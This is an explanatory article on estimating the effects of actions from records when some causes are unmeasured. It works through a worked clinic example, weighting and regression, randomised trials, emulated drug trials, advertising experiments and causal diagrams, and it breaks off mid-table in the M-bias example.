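# Estimating the effects of actions when some causes are hidden

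## Why can records of past decisions mislead about what an action does?

Hospitals, banks and websites keep records of what people decided and what happened next. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, often relies on such records alone. These records can mislead because the people who made the decisions had reasons for them, and those reasons may also affect the outcome. A doctor may keep the gentler of two drugs for frail patients, who do worse than other patients whichever drug they take. If the records omit frailty, it is a hidden (or unobserved) confounder, meaning an unmeasured variable that influences both an action and its outcome. Anyone who compares the drugs using only these records will attribute to the drugs a difference in outcomes that is partly due to frailty.

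### A clinic that keeps no record of age

An imaginary clinic shows how badly records can mislead. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) use this example to introduce the subject in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, and Park and Lee (2026) work through it step by step in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*. Patients with a chronic disease receive one of two treatments, X = 0 or X = 1, and either recover (Y = 1) or do not (Y = 0). Both the choice of treatment and the recovery depend on the patient's age, U, on a scale from 0 to 1 on which every value is equally likely. The doctor knows each patient's age, but privacy rules keep it out of the file, so an analyst who later reads the file sees only X and Y.

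Two equations describe the clinic:

X = 1 if U < 0.8, otherwise X = 0

Y = 1 if U < 0.4 − 0.1X, otherwise Y = 0

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per measured variable, with a probability distribution over the unmeasured inputs U. The equations run only from cause to effect, so age and treatment determine whether a patient recovers, not the reverse.

The equation for X is the doctor's behaviour policy. A policy is a rule that chooses an action from what the decision-maker can see, and the behaviour policy is the rule, often unknown to the analyst, that produced the recorded actions. This doctor gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. The equation for Y is the patients' biology. Younger patients recover more easily, and treatment 1 is slightly the worse of the two, because it fails patients between 0.3 and 0.4 whom treatment 0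 would have cured. Four age groups cover every case:

| Age U | Share of patients | Treatment the doctor gives | Recovers, according to the file? | Would recover on treatment 0? | Would recover on treatment 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | no | yes | no |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | no | no | no |
| 0.8 and above | 0.2 | 0 | no | no | no |

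Out of 1,000 patients in the records, 200 received treatment 0, none of whom recovered, and 800 received treatment 1, of whom 300 recovered. So P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0 and P(Y=1 | X=1) = 300/800 = 0.375, where the bar means "among the records in which". Treatment 1 looks much better.

Taking an action is different from looking up cases in which it was taken. In *Causal inference in statistics*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) represents an action by replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving every other equation unchanged. This is written do(x), which means setting X to x regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. Under do(0) every patient receives treatment 0, and the patients below 0.4 recover, so P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.4. Under do(1) the patients below 0.3 recover, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.3. Treatment 0 is therefore better, the reverse of the ranking in the records.

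The doctor's practice cures 30% of patients. An analyst who took the records at face value would move the oldest fifth to treatment 1 and expect 37.5% of patients to recover, but the rate would stay at 30%. Moving everyone to treatment 0 would cure 40%.

Park and Lee trace the reversal to a difference in who the patients are: the two treatment groups differ in age, whereas an intervention fixes the treatment and leaves the ages of the population alone. Two formulas put the point exactly, with the sums running over the age groups u:

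P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, u) P(u | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, u) P(u)

Only the weights differ. For treatment 0, P(u | x) puts all its weight on the oldest group, where nobody recovers, while P(u) gives weight 0.4 to the two youngest groups, where treatment 0 cures everyone. For treatment 1 the error is milder. The oldest patients are missing from that group, and their absence raises the share of patients below 0.3 from 0.3 to 0.375. If age had no influence on the doctor's choice, or none on recovery, the two formulas would give the same answer. (A causal diagram marks a possible hidden common cause of this kind with a double-headed, or bidirected, edge: X ↔ Y.)

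### More records of the same kind

A larger sample makes matters worse in one way here, although it is the usual remedy for a doubtful estimate, because it makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. If none of 200 patients on treatment 0 recover, the analyst would conclude with 95% confidence that the recovery rate is below about 1.5%. With 200,000 such patients, the upper limit would fall to about 0.0015%, even though treatment 0 would achieve a 40% recovery rate across the clinic.

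No cleverer analysis of the same file would find that 40%, because the file is equally compatible with a world in which treatment 0 is useless. Keep the doctor's rule and the distribution of ages, and replace the biology with this:

Y = 1 if X = 1 and U < 0.3, otherwise Y = 0

Of 1,000 patients in this rival model, the oldest 200 receive treatment 0 and none recover. The other 800 receive treatment 1 and the youngest 300 recover. These counts match the original clinic's, and they would match however many patients were recorded. But in the rival model, giving every patient treatment 0 gives a recovery rate of 0, while treatment 1 gives 0.3, so the right decision is the opposite of the one for the original clinic. The rival model changes only two entries in the table above, the outcomes on treatment 0 for patients below 0.3 and for those between 0.3 and 0.4. The doctor never gave those patients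 treatment 0, so the records contain no evidence about either entry.

Pearl calls a quantity identifiable under a set of assumptions if all models that satisfy those assumptions and generate the same distribution of records give it the same value. Without assumptions beyond the file, the effect of treatment 0 is not identifiable, although the records confine it to a range.

The clinic is not a contrived exception. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that for any structural causal model there is another that yields the same records and different effects of acting. Where the records show some dependence between variables, the proof builds the other model by letting one hidden variable drive everything and letting no measured variable influence any other. Applied to the clinic, the recipe gives a model with the doctor's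 rule unchanged and Y = 1 whenever U < 0.3, whatever the treatment. So one file fits three worlds:

| Model | Recovery in the file, X=0 and X=1 | Recovery under do(0) | Recovery under do(1) | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0 and 0.375 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Rival model | 0 and 0.375 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Treatment has no effect | 0 and 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.3 | neither |

The theorem concerns an analyst who has records and no other knowledge. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues warn against reading it as a proof that causal inference is impossible, since an analyst who can defend some assumptions about the mechanisms may be able to rule out enough of the competing models. The theorem does imply that these assumptions must come from outside the records. Pearl contrasts them with the prior beliefs that Bayesian statisticians assign to ordinary statistical quantities. Those priors matter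 less as the sample grows, but causal assumptions matter just as much however many records there are.

### Two standard corrections, and what they assume

Statisticians have two standard corrections for unequal treatment groups. Both also appear in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The task there is called off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well one policy would do from records produced by another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) equates the statistician's treatment assignment mechanism with a behaviour policy, and inverse-probability weighting with importance sampling.

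Inverse-probability weighting starts from the thought that a patient who received a rarely given treatment has to stand in for many who did not. Let S be whatever the file records about a patient before treatment. The analyst estimates the propensity P(x | s), the probability that a patient with characteristics s received treatment x, and divides each outcome by it:

E[Y | do(x)] = average over all records of (Y if the patient received x, otherwise 0) / P(x | s)

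The clinic's file records only X and Y, so S is empty and the propensity of treatment 0 is 0.2. Each of the 200 patients on treatment 0 therefore counts five times, but none of them recovered, so the weighted recovery rate is 0. For treatment 1, each of the 300 recoveries counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, which makes 375 per 1,000, or 0.375. Both rates are the same as in the raw comparison.

Regression goes the other way round. The analyst first estimates the average outcome for each treatment among patients with characteristics s, then averages those estimates over the whole population:

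E[Y | do(x)] = Σ E[Y | x, s] P(s)

With S empty, the weighting formula gives the average outcome among the patients who received x, so the results are again 0 and 0.375. The two formulas agree because each combination of x and s occurs with probability P(x, s), and dividing P(x, s) by P(x | s) gives P(s), the weight used in the regression formula. With real samples the two methods can differ a little, but an analyst who finds that they agree has learned nothing about hidden confounding.

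The weighting went wrong because 0.2 is not the propensity the doctor used. The doctor gave treatment 0 with probability 1 to patients above 0.8 and with probability 0 to everyone else. *Cross-Head Attention Uplift Network with Inverse Propensity Score under Unobserved Confounding* (2026), a paper on predicting how much a treatment changes individual outcomes, states the general rule that the weighting is unbiased if and only if the weights come from the true propensity, which takes the hidden variable into account.

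Both corrections therefore need an assumption that Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee call "no unmeasured confounder", also called the no-hidden-confounder assumption. First, the analyst must take into account every measured variable that the behaviour policy used. Second, anything else that influenced the recorded action, such as a whim or a coin toss, must be independent of the unmeasured causes of all the other variables. The action is then as good as random given S. The first requirement is easy to overlook. An analyst who has a complete file but leaves out a column that the doctor consulted recreates the problem.

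The assumption does not require measuring every cause of the outcome. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues describe a drug for a disease to which a quarter of people have an unmeasured natural resistance. The drug saves every resistant patient who takes it, and everyone else who takes it dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Hypertension, which the file records, occurs in 95% of resistant people and in nobody else. The doctors prescribe the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of those without.

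In the raw records 74% of patients on the drug survive, against 32% of those off it. Giving the drug to everyone would save 25%, and giving it to no one would save 40%, so this example reverses as the clinic does. But here the analyst can repair the comparison by splitting the file according to hypertension:

| Group | Share of patients | Survival on the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
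| Hypertension | 0.2375 | 1.000 | 0.700 |
| No hypertension | 0.7625 | 0.016 | 0.307 |

Averaging each survival column with the shares as weights gives the correct answers, 0.25 and 0.40. Resistance is still unmeasured, but it no longer biases the estimates because it affected the doctors' choices only through a recorded symptom.

Adding age to the clinic's file would not have made it good enough. No patient below 0.8 ever received treatment 0, so the weighting formula would divide by zero and the regression would have no cases from which to estimate an average. Both methods also need overlap (or positivity), which means that every action being evaluated was sometimes taken in every recorded situation. A doctor who follows a rigid rule violates this condition even if the rule is fully recorded.

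Suppose a less rigid doctor follows the old rule for nine patients in ten and does the opposite for the tenth. Among the 800 patients with ages below 0.8, 80 now receive treatment 0 and 40 of them recover, while 720 receive treatment 1 and 270 recover. Among the 200 oldest, 180 receive treatment 0 and 20 receive treatment 1, and nobody recovers. If the file omits age, the recovery rates are 40/260 = 0.154 for treatment 0 and 270/740 = 0.365 for treatment 1, so treatment 1 still wrongly looks better. If the file also records whether each patient is above or below 0.8, we can weight each of the 40 recoveries on treatment 0 by 10 and each of the 270 on treatment 1 by 1/0.9, which gives 400 and 300 recoveries per 1,000 patients. Regression gives the same rates, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3 for treatment 1.

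An analyst can check overlap by counting cases in the file, but there is no comparable check for hidden confounders. Pearl states that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding bias. The clinic's three models show why, since one has no treatment effect and another has a large one, yet both produce the same file. The assumption that there are no hidden confounders has to rest on knowledge of how people made the decisions, and that knowledge often suggests the assumption is false. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the case of a doctor who relies on both the patient's chart and clinical intuition, which the data don't record. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) points out that even a factor that is easy to name may be too expensive or impossible to record.

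### Randomising the action

When a hidden variable influences the action, the most direct remedy is to choose the action at random. If a fair coin decides each patient's treatment, with heads for treatment 0 and tails for treatment 1, the doctor's equation in the structural causal model is replaced by one in which X depends only on the coin. The coin is independent of age, so P(u | x) equals P(u) and the two formulas from the clinic coincide. Of 1,000 patients, about 500 receive treatment 0 and about 200 of them recover, a rate of 0.4. About 500 receive treatment 1 and about 150 of them recover, a rate of 0.3. Estimating these rates doesn't require measuring age or even knowing that it matters.

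Randomisation comes from farming research. The statistician R. A. Fisher joined Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, in 1919. According to Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, Fisher introduced randomisation in 1925, and the first careful argument for it followed a year later in Fisher (1926), *The arrangement of field experiments*. Two plots in one field give different yields even when a farmer treats them alike, because the soil varies. Soil plays the same role here as age does in the clinic. If the better plots get the manure, the effect of their soil will be mistaken for an effect of the manure.

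In a note on the 1926 paper, Fisher named two aims, to make field experiments more precise and to obtain a valid estimate of their error, and remarked that experimenters had somewhat confused the two. A random draw serves the second aim. If half the plots receive manure by lot and the manure does nothing, the gap in yield between manured and unmanured plots will on average be as large as one would expect from the variation among plots within each group. The experimenter can therefore judge from the experiment itself whether a gap is too large to be explained by differences in soil.

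Speed notes that when the paper appeared, Fisher could not have pointed to any experiment successfully designed and analysed on these principles. Within about ten years, researchers were applying them to sugar in Australia, rubber in Malaya, cotton in the Sudan and tea in India. Drug trials and internet companies' tests of different product versions on different users work in the same way.

William Gosset, who published as "Student", disagreed. He held that a carefully balanced layout could beat a random one, and kept up the dispute until his death in 1937. For one such layout, in which the experimenter alternates narrow strips of two varieties, Speed thinks Gosset was right that the gain in precision outweighed the theoretical objection. Speed also finds that Fisher never properly dealt with what to do when the draw produces an obviously lopsided arrangement. In a trial of ten patients,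 the coin could easily put most of the old ones on the same treatment. Randomisation removes the systematic link between age and treatment but leaves accidental differences. Those shrink as the trial grows, whereas the bias in the clinic's file stays the same size however many patients are added.

Experiments would settle most such questions if people could always run them. But an experiment is often too expensive, or unethical, as when doctors already have good reason to think that one of the treatments does harm. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) uses the cost of experiments to motivate inference from observation alone. Experimenters also can't set some variables, such as a patient's age. And many trials that do take place are incomplete, because experimenters can assign a treatment but can't make people take it.

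That last difficulty can bring the hidden confounder back. Suppose the clinic assigns treatments by tossing its coin, but the oldest fifth of patients insist on treatment 0 whatever the result. Of 1,000 patients, 600 take treatment 0: the 500 assigned to it and 100 older patients who refused treatment 1. Of these 600, 200 recover, a rate of 0.333. Of the 400 who take treatment 1, 150 recover, a rate of 0.375. An analyst who compares patients by the treatment they took wrongly ranks treatment 1 higher, as in the doctor's file, even though the trial was randomised. Comparing them by the treatment they were assigned gives recovery rates of 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.3 for treatment 1. These rates show the effects of being offered a treatment, and they equal the effects of taking it here only because the patients who refused would not have recovered on either.

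## How far do conclusions from records differ from those of trials?

The imaginary clinic in the previous section shows that records can mislead, but not how often or by how much. Researchers can find out by studying the same question in both records and a randomised trial. They use the trial as the benchmark and treat the difference between the two results as the error in the result from records.

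Hidden confounders are only one possible reason a study of records and a trial can reach different conclusions. The trial may have enrolled older patients, started counting outcomes at a different time, or defined the outcome differently, and chance affects both results.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Between 1982 and 1992, annual US prescriptions of hormones for women after menopause rose from 13.6 million to 31.7 million. Hormones relieve hot flashes and prevent bone loss, and several cohort studies, which follow groups of people without assigning their treatment, suggested that they also protect the heart. A 1998 analysis that pooled these studies, cited in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, found that women taking oestrogen with progestin had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease of other women (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.84).

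In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative reported on a trial that had randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to these two hormones or a placebo. After five years the hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63), meaning that the women on hormones developed heart disease at a rate 29% higher than those on the placebo.

Hidden confounding was an obvious possible explanation, since women who seek out a preventive treatment may be richer or take better care of their health. But the studies also began following women at different points in their treatment. *Point*, an article on whether researchers should follow people only from their first use of a drug, explains that the cohort studies started with current users. Most of these women had already passed the early period in which hormones raise the risk.

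An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 women start hormones, 1,000 otherwise identical women do not, and these numbers have a first heart attack:

| Period | Women on hormones | Women not on hormones |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | 30 | 20 |
| Years 3 to 10 | 70 | 80 |
| All ten years | 100 | 100 |

A trial that follows all the women from the first day finds 1.5 times as many heart attacks among those on hormones as among the others after two years, and no difference after ten. A cohort study that begins in year 3 and enrols only women who have not had a heart attack finds 70 heart attacks among 970 hormone users (7.2%) and 80 among 980 non-users (8.2%). In the cohort study, hormones therefore seem to protect the heart, even though there is no hidden confounder.

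HERS, a real trial that gave hormones or a placebo to women who already had coronary disease, shows a similar pattern. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reports a hazard ratio of 1.52 in the first year, 0.67 in years four and five, and 0.99 overall. The 0.67 is weak evidence of a late benefit, because the women most vulnerable to hormones may have had their heart attacks by then, and the remaining women no longer form two random groups.

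Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, tested this explanation on the Nurses' Health Study, a large cohort of American nurses. They treated the cohort as a sequence of trials. In each one, they took the women eligible at that point and compared those who were starting hormones with those who were not, from then on. They analysed the data by the women's initial choice, much as trials are usually analysed by assigned treatment. They also used inverse-probability weighting to adjust for women who later started or stopped hormones.

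| Women and period | Hazard ratio by initial choice | Hazard ratio adjusted for later changes |
|---|---|---|
| All, first 2 years | 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) | 1.61 (0.97 to 2.66) |
| All, entire follow-up | 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) | 0.98 (0.66 to 1.49) |
| Within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) | 0.54 (0.19 to 1.51) |
| Later after menopause | 1.12 (0.84 to 1.48) | 1.20 (0.78 to 1.84) |

The large protective effect disappeared in the new analysis. Hernán and colleagues judged the estimates based on women's initial choice of treatment to be similar to the trial's, and concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining discrepancies. The new analysis used the same nurses, with the same unrecorded characteristics, so a strong hidden confounder should have kept much of its influence.

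However, the intervals are wide. The estimate for the first two years is compatible with anything from a slight benefit to a doubled risk, so moderate hidden confounding remains possible. The analysts also knew the trial's result before they began. Hernán later recalled that some co-authors published their own commentaries on the paper, a few of them quite critical.

Newer evidence also suggests that the trials and the cohorts studied different women. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* covers 26 trials and 47 observational studies published between 2000 and 2019. The women in the trials were older and had more underlying disease. Both kinds of study found more blood clots in the veins among women on hormones, with a relative risk of 1.70 in the trials and 1.32 in the observational studies. Only the observational studies found fewer heart attacks,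 with a relative risk of 0.79.

### Drug trials emulated in insurance records

Researchers need many comparisons to see whether one case is typical. An emulation is a study of existing records designed to copy a particular trial, with the same entry rules, treatments and outcome. Wang and Schneeweiss (2023), in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, report on RCT-DUPLICATE, which emulated 32 drug trials using three American databases of insurance claims. For each trial, the team matched patients on their propensity to receive the drug, aiming to balance the groups on more than 100 characteristics. It registered every protocol before looking at how the drugs and outcomes were related.

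Across the pairs, the correlation between the trial's effect and the emulated one was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Removing one or two outlying pairs changes the correlation to between 0.44 and 0.86. In 66% of pairs, the estimate from the records fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. For two trials, the team finished its analysis before the trial results came out, and its estimates agreed with both. One of these was an easy test because the trial's confidence interval was wide, from 0.59 to 2.79.

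Individual trials are more informative about confounding than the average. The table gives hazard ratios for five trials of diabetes drugs, which measured heart attacks and other cardiovascular events, and one trial in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease:

| Trial | Randomised result | Records, before matching | Records, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
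| EMPA-REG (diabetes) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| TECOS (diabetes) | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| CARMELINA (diabetes) | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| IMPACT (COPD) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

In LEADER and EMPA-REG, matching on recorded characteristics removed most of the error. SAVOR-TIMI, TECOS and CARMELINA are the most likely cases of hidden confounding. All three trials compared a new drug with a placebo, which doctors do not prescribe in ordinary practice, so the team used patients starting a drug from an older, much cheaper class as the comparison group. Wang and Schneeweiss expected patients on the two drugs to differ in social and economic circumstances, which insurance claims record poorly. In all three cases the new drug looks protective in the records but makes no clear difference in the trial, as one would expect if better-off patients received it.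 TECOS and CARMELINA still passed all of the project's tests of agreement, so those tests can miss a bias of around 10%.

The error for IMPACT was in the opposite direction, probably for a different reason. The trial enrolled patients already taking maintenance drugs and made them stop when it assigned their treatment. Stopping can cause a temporary rise in the events the trial counts, and doctors in ordinary practice would rarely stop the drugs this way. The records and the trial therefore concern different questions, and even a perfect measurement of every confounder would not remove the difference between their results.

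Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, looked for such causes across 29 of the pairs. They measured how much the gaps varied beyond what chance would produce, on a scale where 1 means no excess. The figure fell from 1.90 to about 1.00 once they accounted for three features of the trials: treatment that began in hospital, where insurance claims do not record drugs; maintenance drugs that patients had to stop; and drug effects that appear only after long use, which patients in ordinary practice often don't reach. Whether the trial had used a placebo explained little of the variation, though researchers had expected confounding to be worst in comparisons with placebo.

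This is evidence against hidden confounding as the main source of disagreement in these trials, but it is exploratory because Heyard and colleagues chose the three features from 1,024 possible combinations using only 29 pairs. It is also weak evidence about other questions, because the project selected trials for which the databases contained the most important confounders.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, gathered a broader set of 106 pairs from 49 studies, about half of them using claims data. The correlation was 0.58 across all pairs and 0.83 in the 62 pairs where the emulation copied the trial closely. Estimates from the records showed no overall tendency to err in one direction, but in 41% of pairs they differed from the trial's by at least 20%.

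Published emulations may also look more accurate than they are. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol, and emulators usually knew the result they were trying to reproduce. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Hemkens and colleagues, which covered 16 comparisons in which the study of records came out before the trial. The studies of records markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment.

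### Advertising experiments on Facebook

Online advertising allows a cleaner comparison, because the experiment and the records can come from the same users in the same weeks. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer's *Close Enough?* (2022) analysed 663 experiments that ran on Facebook in the United States from November 2019. The median experiment involved more than seven million users. Facebook randomly assigned each user to a control group, which never saw the advertisement, or a test group, which might see it. In the median experiment, about 77% of the test group saw it.

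Suppose an experiment has 100,000 users in each group. In the test group, 80,000 users see the advertisement and 1,120 of them buy the product, while 80 of the 20,000 who don't see it also buy. In the control group, 1,100 users buy. The test group therefore has 100 extra purchases, all of which must come from users who saw the advertisement. Those users would have made 1,020 purchases without it, so the increase, which advertisers call the lift, is 100/1,020, or about 10%. An analyst without a control group would compare the 1.4% of viewers who bought with the 0.4% of non-viewers who bought, and report a lift of 250%.

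The users who see an advertisement differ from the others because people who spend more time online have more chances both to see it and to buy. Facebook also favours users whom it predicts will buy. Gordon and colleagues tried to correct for this using only the test group and more than 5,000 recorded features. They used propensity-score matching and double machine learning, which combines a model of who sees the advertisement with a model of who buys, much as one might combine the weighting and regression of the previous section. The median lifts were:

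| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods usually came closer to the experiment than the raw comparison did, but both remained far off. Most of the remaining gap must come from hidden confounding and errors in the models, because differences in population, timing or the definition of the outcome cannot explain it, and with millions of users chance can explain little of it. Gordon and colleagues think the problem lies mainly in the data. Facebook decides who sees an advertisement by running an auction each time a space becomes available, and it does not normally store everything that went into each decision. Some of the hidden confounders are therefore variables that its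 system used and then discarded.

The errors were smaller in campaigns where few users would have bought anything without the advertisement, because there was little selection to correct. They were larger in campaigns aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser. Advertising may be close to a worst case for estimating effects from records, because the system chooses who sees an advertisement by their predicted outcome. A doctor choosing between two similar drugs has less reason to choose by predicted outcome.

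### A sepsis policy learned from records

These comparisons each concern a single choice, but treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, takes a series of decisions about fluids and about drugs that raise blood pressure. In 2018, researchers presented the AI Clinician, a policy for these decisions that they obtained by reinforcement learning. According to *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, they inferred candidate strategies from the records of past patients and examined how closely clinicians' actions matched them.

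*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* raises the main objection to such policies, which is that learning them from records requires assuming there are no hidden confounders. This is rarely true in intensive care, where clinicians also rely on unrecorded intuition. If they give larger doses to patients who look sicker than their charts suggest, a program trained on those records may wrongly estimate that large doses are harmful.

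Testing the policy on old records brings in the same confounders and adds other problems. Importance sampling requires the behaviour policy, which here is the rule that clinicians follow, and nobody knows that rule. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* points out that a terrible policy could score well even if the rule were known. Suppose clinicians leave 800 mild cases untreated, of whom 40 die, and treat all 200 critical cases, of whom 80 die. Overall mortality is 12%. The only records that match a policy of treating nobody are those of the mild cases, where mortality is 5%, so the policy appears to save lives even though it leaves the critically ill untreated. This is a failure of overlap. The same paper cites earlier research arguing that even the best evaluation methods may fail to distinguish obviously good sepsis policies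 from obviously bad ones.

Long sequences also leave very few matching patients. If clinicians agree with a policy half the time at each of ten decisions, they agree on all ten for one patient in 1,024. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, a study of a sedative used in intensive care, reports an effective sample size of 3 from 2,531 patients, so the weighted records contained about as much information as three patients treated under the new policy would have. The paper on SEP-1 compliance recommends treating the output of most such programs as hypotheses and evaluating the programs prospectively, with measures of safety, before using them to guide treatment.

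## How does a causal diagram show variables that nobody measured?

An analyst cannot determine an action's effect from records alone and has to add assumptions about how the variables influence one another. A causal diagram shows those assumptions, with one node for each measured variable. Hidden variables appear only as edges between the measured variables they affect.

### From equations to edges

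Two rules turn a structural causal model into a diagram:

- Draw an arrow V → W if V appears in the equation for W.
- Draw a bidirected edge V ↔ W if the equations for V and W share an unmeasured input, or if their unmeasured inputs are statistically dependent.

In the imaginary clinic, the doctor's choice X depends on age, and recovery Y depends on the treatment and on age. The file omits age, so the diagram has two nodes and two edges:

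X → Y, X ↔ Y

The same diagram describes any multi-armed bandit with a hidden cause. In a multi-armed bandit, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions and receives a reward.

The diagram leaves out most of the model. Park and Lee show that a model in which treatment and recovery share two hidden causes has the same diagram as the clinic model, which has one hidden cause. In their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues reverse the biology so that treatment 1 becomes the better one, and the diagram stays the same.

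An edge stands for a possible influence, so X → Y is also consistent with a treatment that has no effect. The missing edges represent the assumptions. An analyst who leaves out V → W assumes that V does not appear in the equation for W, and one who leaves out V ↔ W assumes that the unmeasured inputs of V and W are independent. Removing X ↔ Y from the clinic's diagram would mean assuming that there are no hidden confounders. With both edges in place, the only assumption is that recovery does not influence the earlier choice of treatment.

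Repeated decisions need a larger diagram. In a Markov decision process, the reward and the next state depend on the past only through the current state and action. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a shop manager who sees each day whether the stock is full (S), decides whether to buy more (X) and earns a profit (Y). The next day's stock is S′. Mistakes that nobody records influence the manager's decision, the profit and the next day's stock, which makes this a confounded Markov decision process. The diagram for one day is:

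S → X, S → Y, X → Y, S → S′, X → S′

X ↔ Y, X ↔ S′, Y ↔ S′

The mistakes on different days are independent, so the diagram has no bidirected edge between one day's decision and the next. If the same careless employee caused mistakes every day, the diagram would need that edge.

### Removing hidden nodes from a larger graph

Analysts often start with a graph that includes the hidden variables as nodes. A procedure called latent projection reduces it to the measured variables. It keeps every edge between two measured variables and adds two kinds of edge:

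- V → W, if the arrows lead from V to W through hidden nodes only.
- V ↔ W, if a path through hidden nodes only has an arrowhead at V and another at W, and no two arrowheads meet along the way.

Suppose a treatment works by raising the level of a drug in the blood, income influences both which treatment a patient gets and the patient's diet, and diet influences recovery. If the data include only treatment (X) and recovery (Y), the path treatment → blood level → recovery becomes X → Y, and the path treatment ← income → diet → recovery becomes X ↔ Y. If treatment and recovery both influence the length of the hospital stay, also unmeasured, that adds no edge because both arrows point into the hidden variable.

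Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues (2024) note in *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* that the reduced graph implies the same independences among the measured variables as the original. But it loses some detail, because one hidden cause of three measured variables becomes the same three bidirected edges as three hidden causes that each affect a different pair of them.

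### Open and blocked paths

A rule called d-separation gives the independences that a diagram implies. A path is any chain of edges between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A collider is a node on the path where two arrowheads meet, including those of bidirected edges, as in → Z ←, ↔ Z ← or ↔ Z ↔.

Suppose the analyst compares only records that have the same values for a set of variables S. This is called conditioning on S. S blocks a path if either of these holds:

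- The path contains a node in S that is not a collider.
- The path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in S. (The descendants of a variable are those it influences, directly or through others.)

A path that the set of variables S does not block is open. If S blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given S in every distribution that the diagram allows. If any path is open, they are dependent given S in at least one such distribution.

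The rule for colliders is less obvious. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, explain it with a sprinkler on a timer. We can't tell from the weather whether the sprinkler has run, but if the grass is wet and the day is sunny, it probably has. Wet grass is a collider, a common effect of rain and the sprinkler. Once we know the effect has occurred, evidence against one cause is evidence for the other.

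In the shop, every path from the past to tomorrow's stock passes through today's stock and leaves it by an outgoing arrow, so conditioning on today's stock blocks the path. The records therefore look like those of an ordinary Markov decision process, and checking whether the past adds information will not reveal the hidden mistakes.

### Choosing what to adjust for

Analysts use d-separation to decide which variables to adjust for. A backdoor path from X to Y is a path whose first edge points into X (X ← or X ↔). A set S satisfies the backdoor criterion if it contains no descendant of X and blocks every backdoor path. The regression formula from the first section, Σ P(y | x, s) P(s), then gives P(y | do(x)).

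No set of variables satisfies the backdoor criterion in the clinic example, because the path X ↔ Y has no variable in the middle to condition on. The diagram for the earlier example of natural resistance to a disease is H → X, X → Y, H ↔ Y, where H is hypertension. Its only backdoor path is X ← H ↔ Y, and conditioning on H blocks it, so H satisfies the criterion.

Adjusting for a variable can also create a bias. Suppose one hidden variable influences the treatment X and a recorded variable Z, and another hidden variable influences Z and the recovery Y:

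X → Y, X ↔ Z ↔ Y

Z is a collider, so the backdoor path is blocked until the analyst adjusts for Z. The error caused by adjusting is called M-bias because the graph is shaped like an M when its hidden nodes are drawn in.

Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, give an extreme numerical example. The hidden variables are two biased coins, with U₁ = 1 for 60% of people and U₂ = 1 for 40%. Z is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. People with U₁ = 1 take treatment 1 with probability 0.9, and the others with probability 0.1. People with U₂ = 0 recover with probability 0.9 on treatment 1 and 0.1 on treatment 0, and for people with U₂ = 1 these figures are reversed. Giving everyone treatment 1 would therefore cure 58%, against 42% for treatment 0, a difference of 0.16. Out of 10,000 people:

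| Group | On treatment 1 | Recovered | On treatment 0 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 3,400 | 2,932 (86.2%) | 1,800 | 1,332 (74.0%) |
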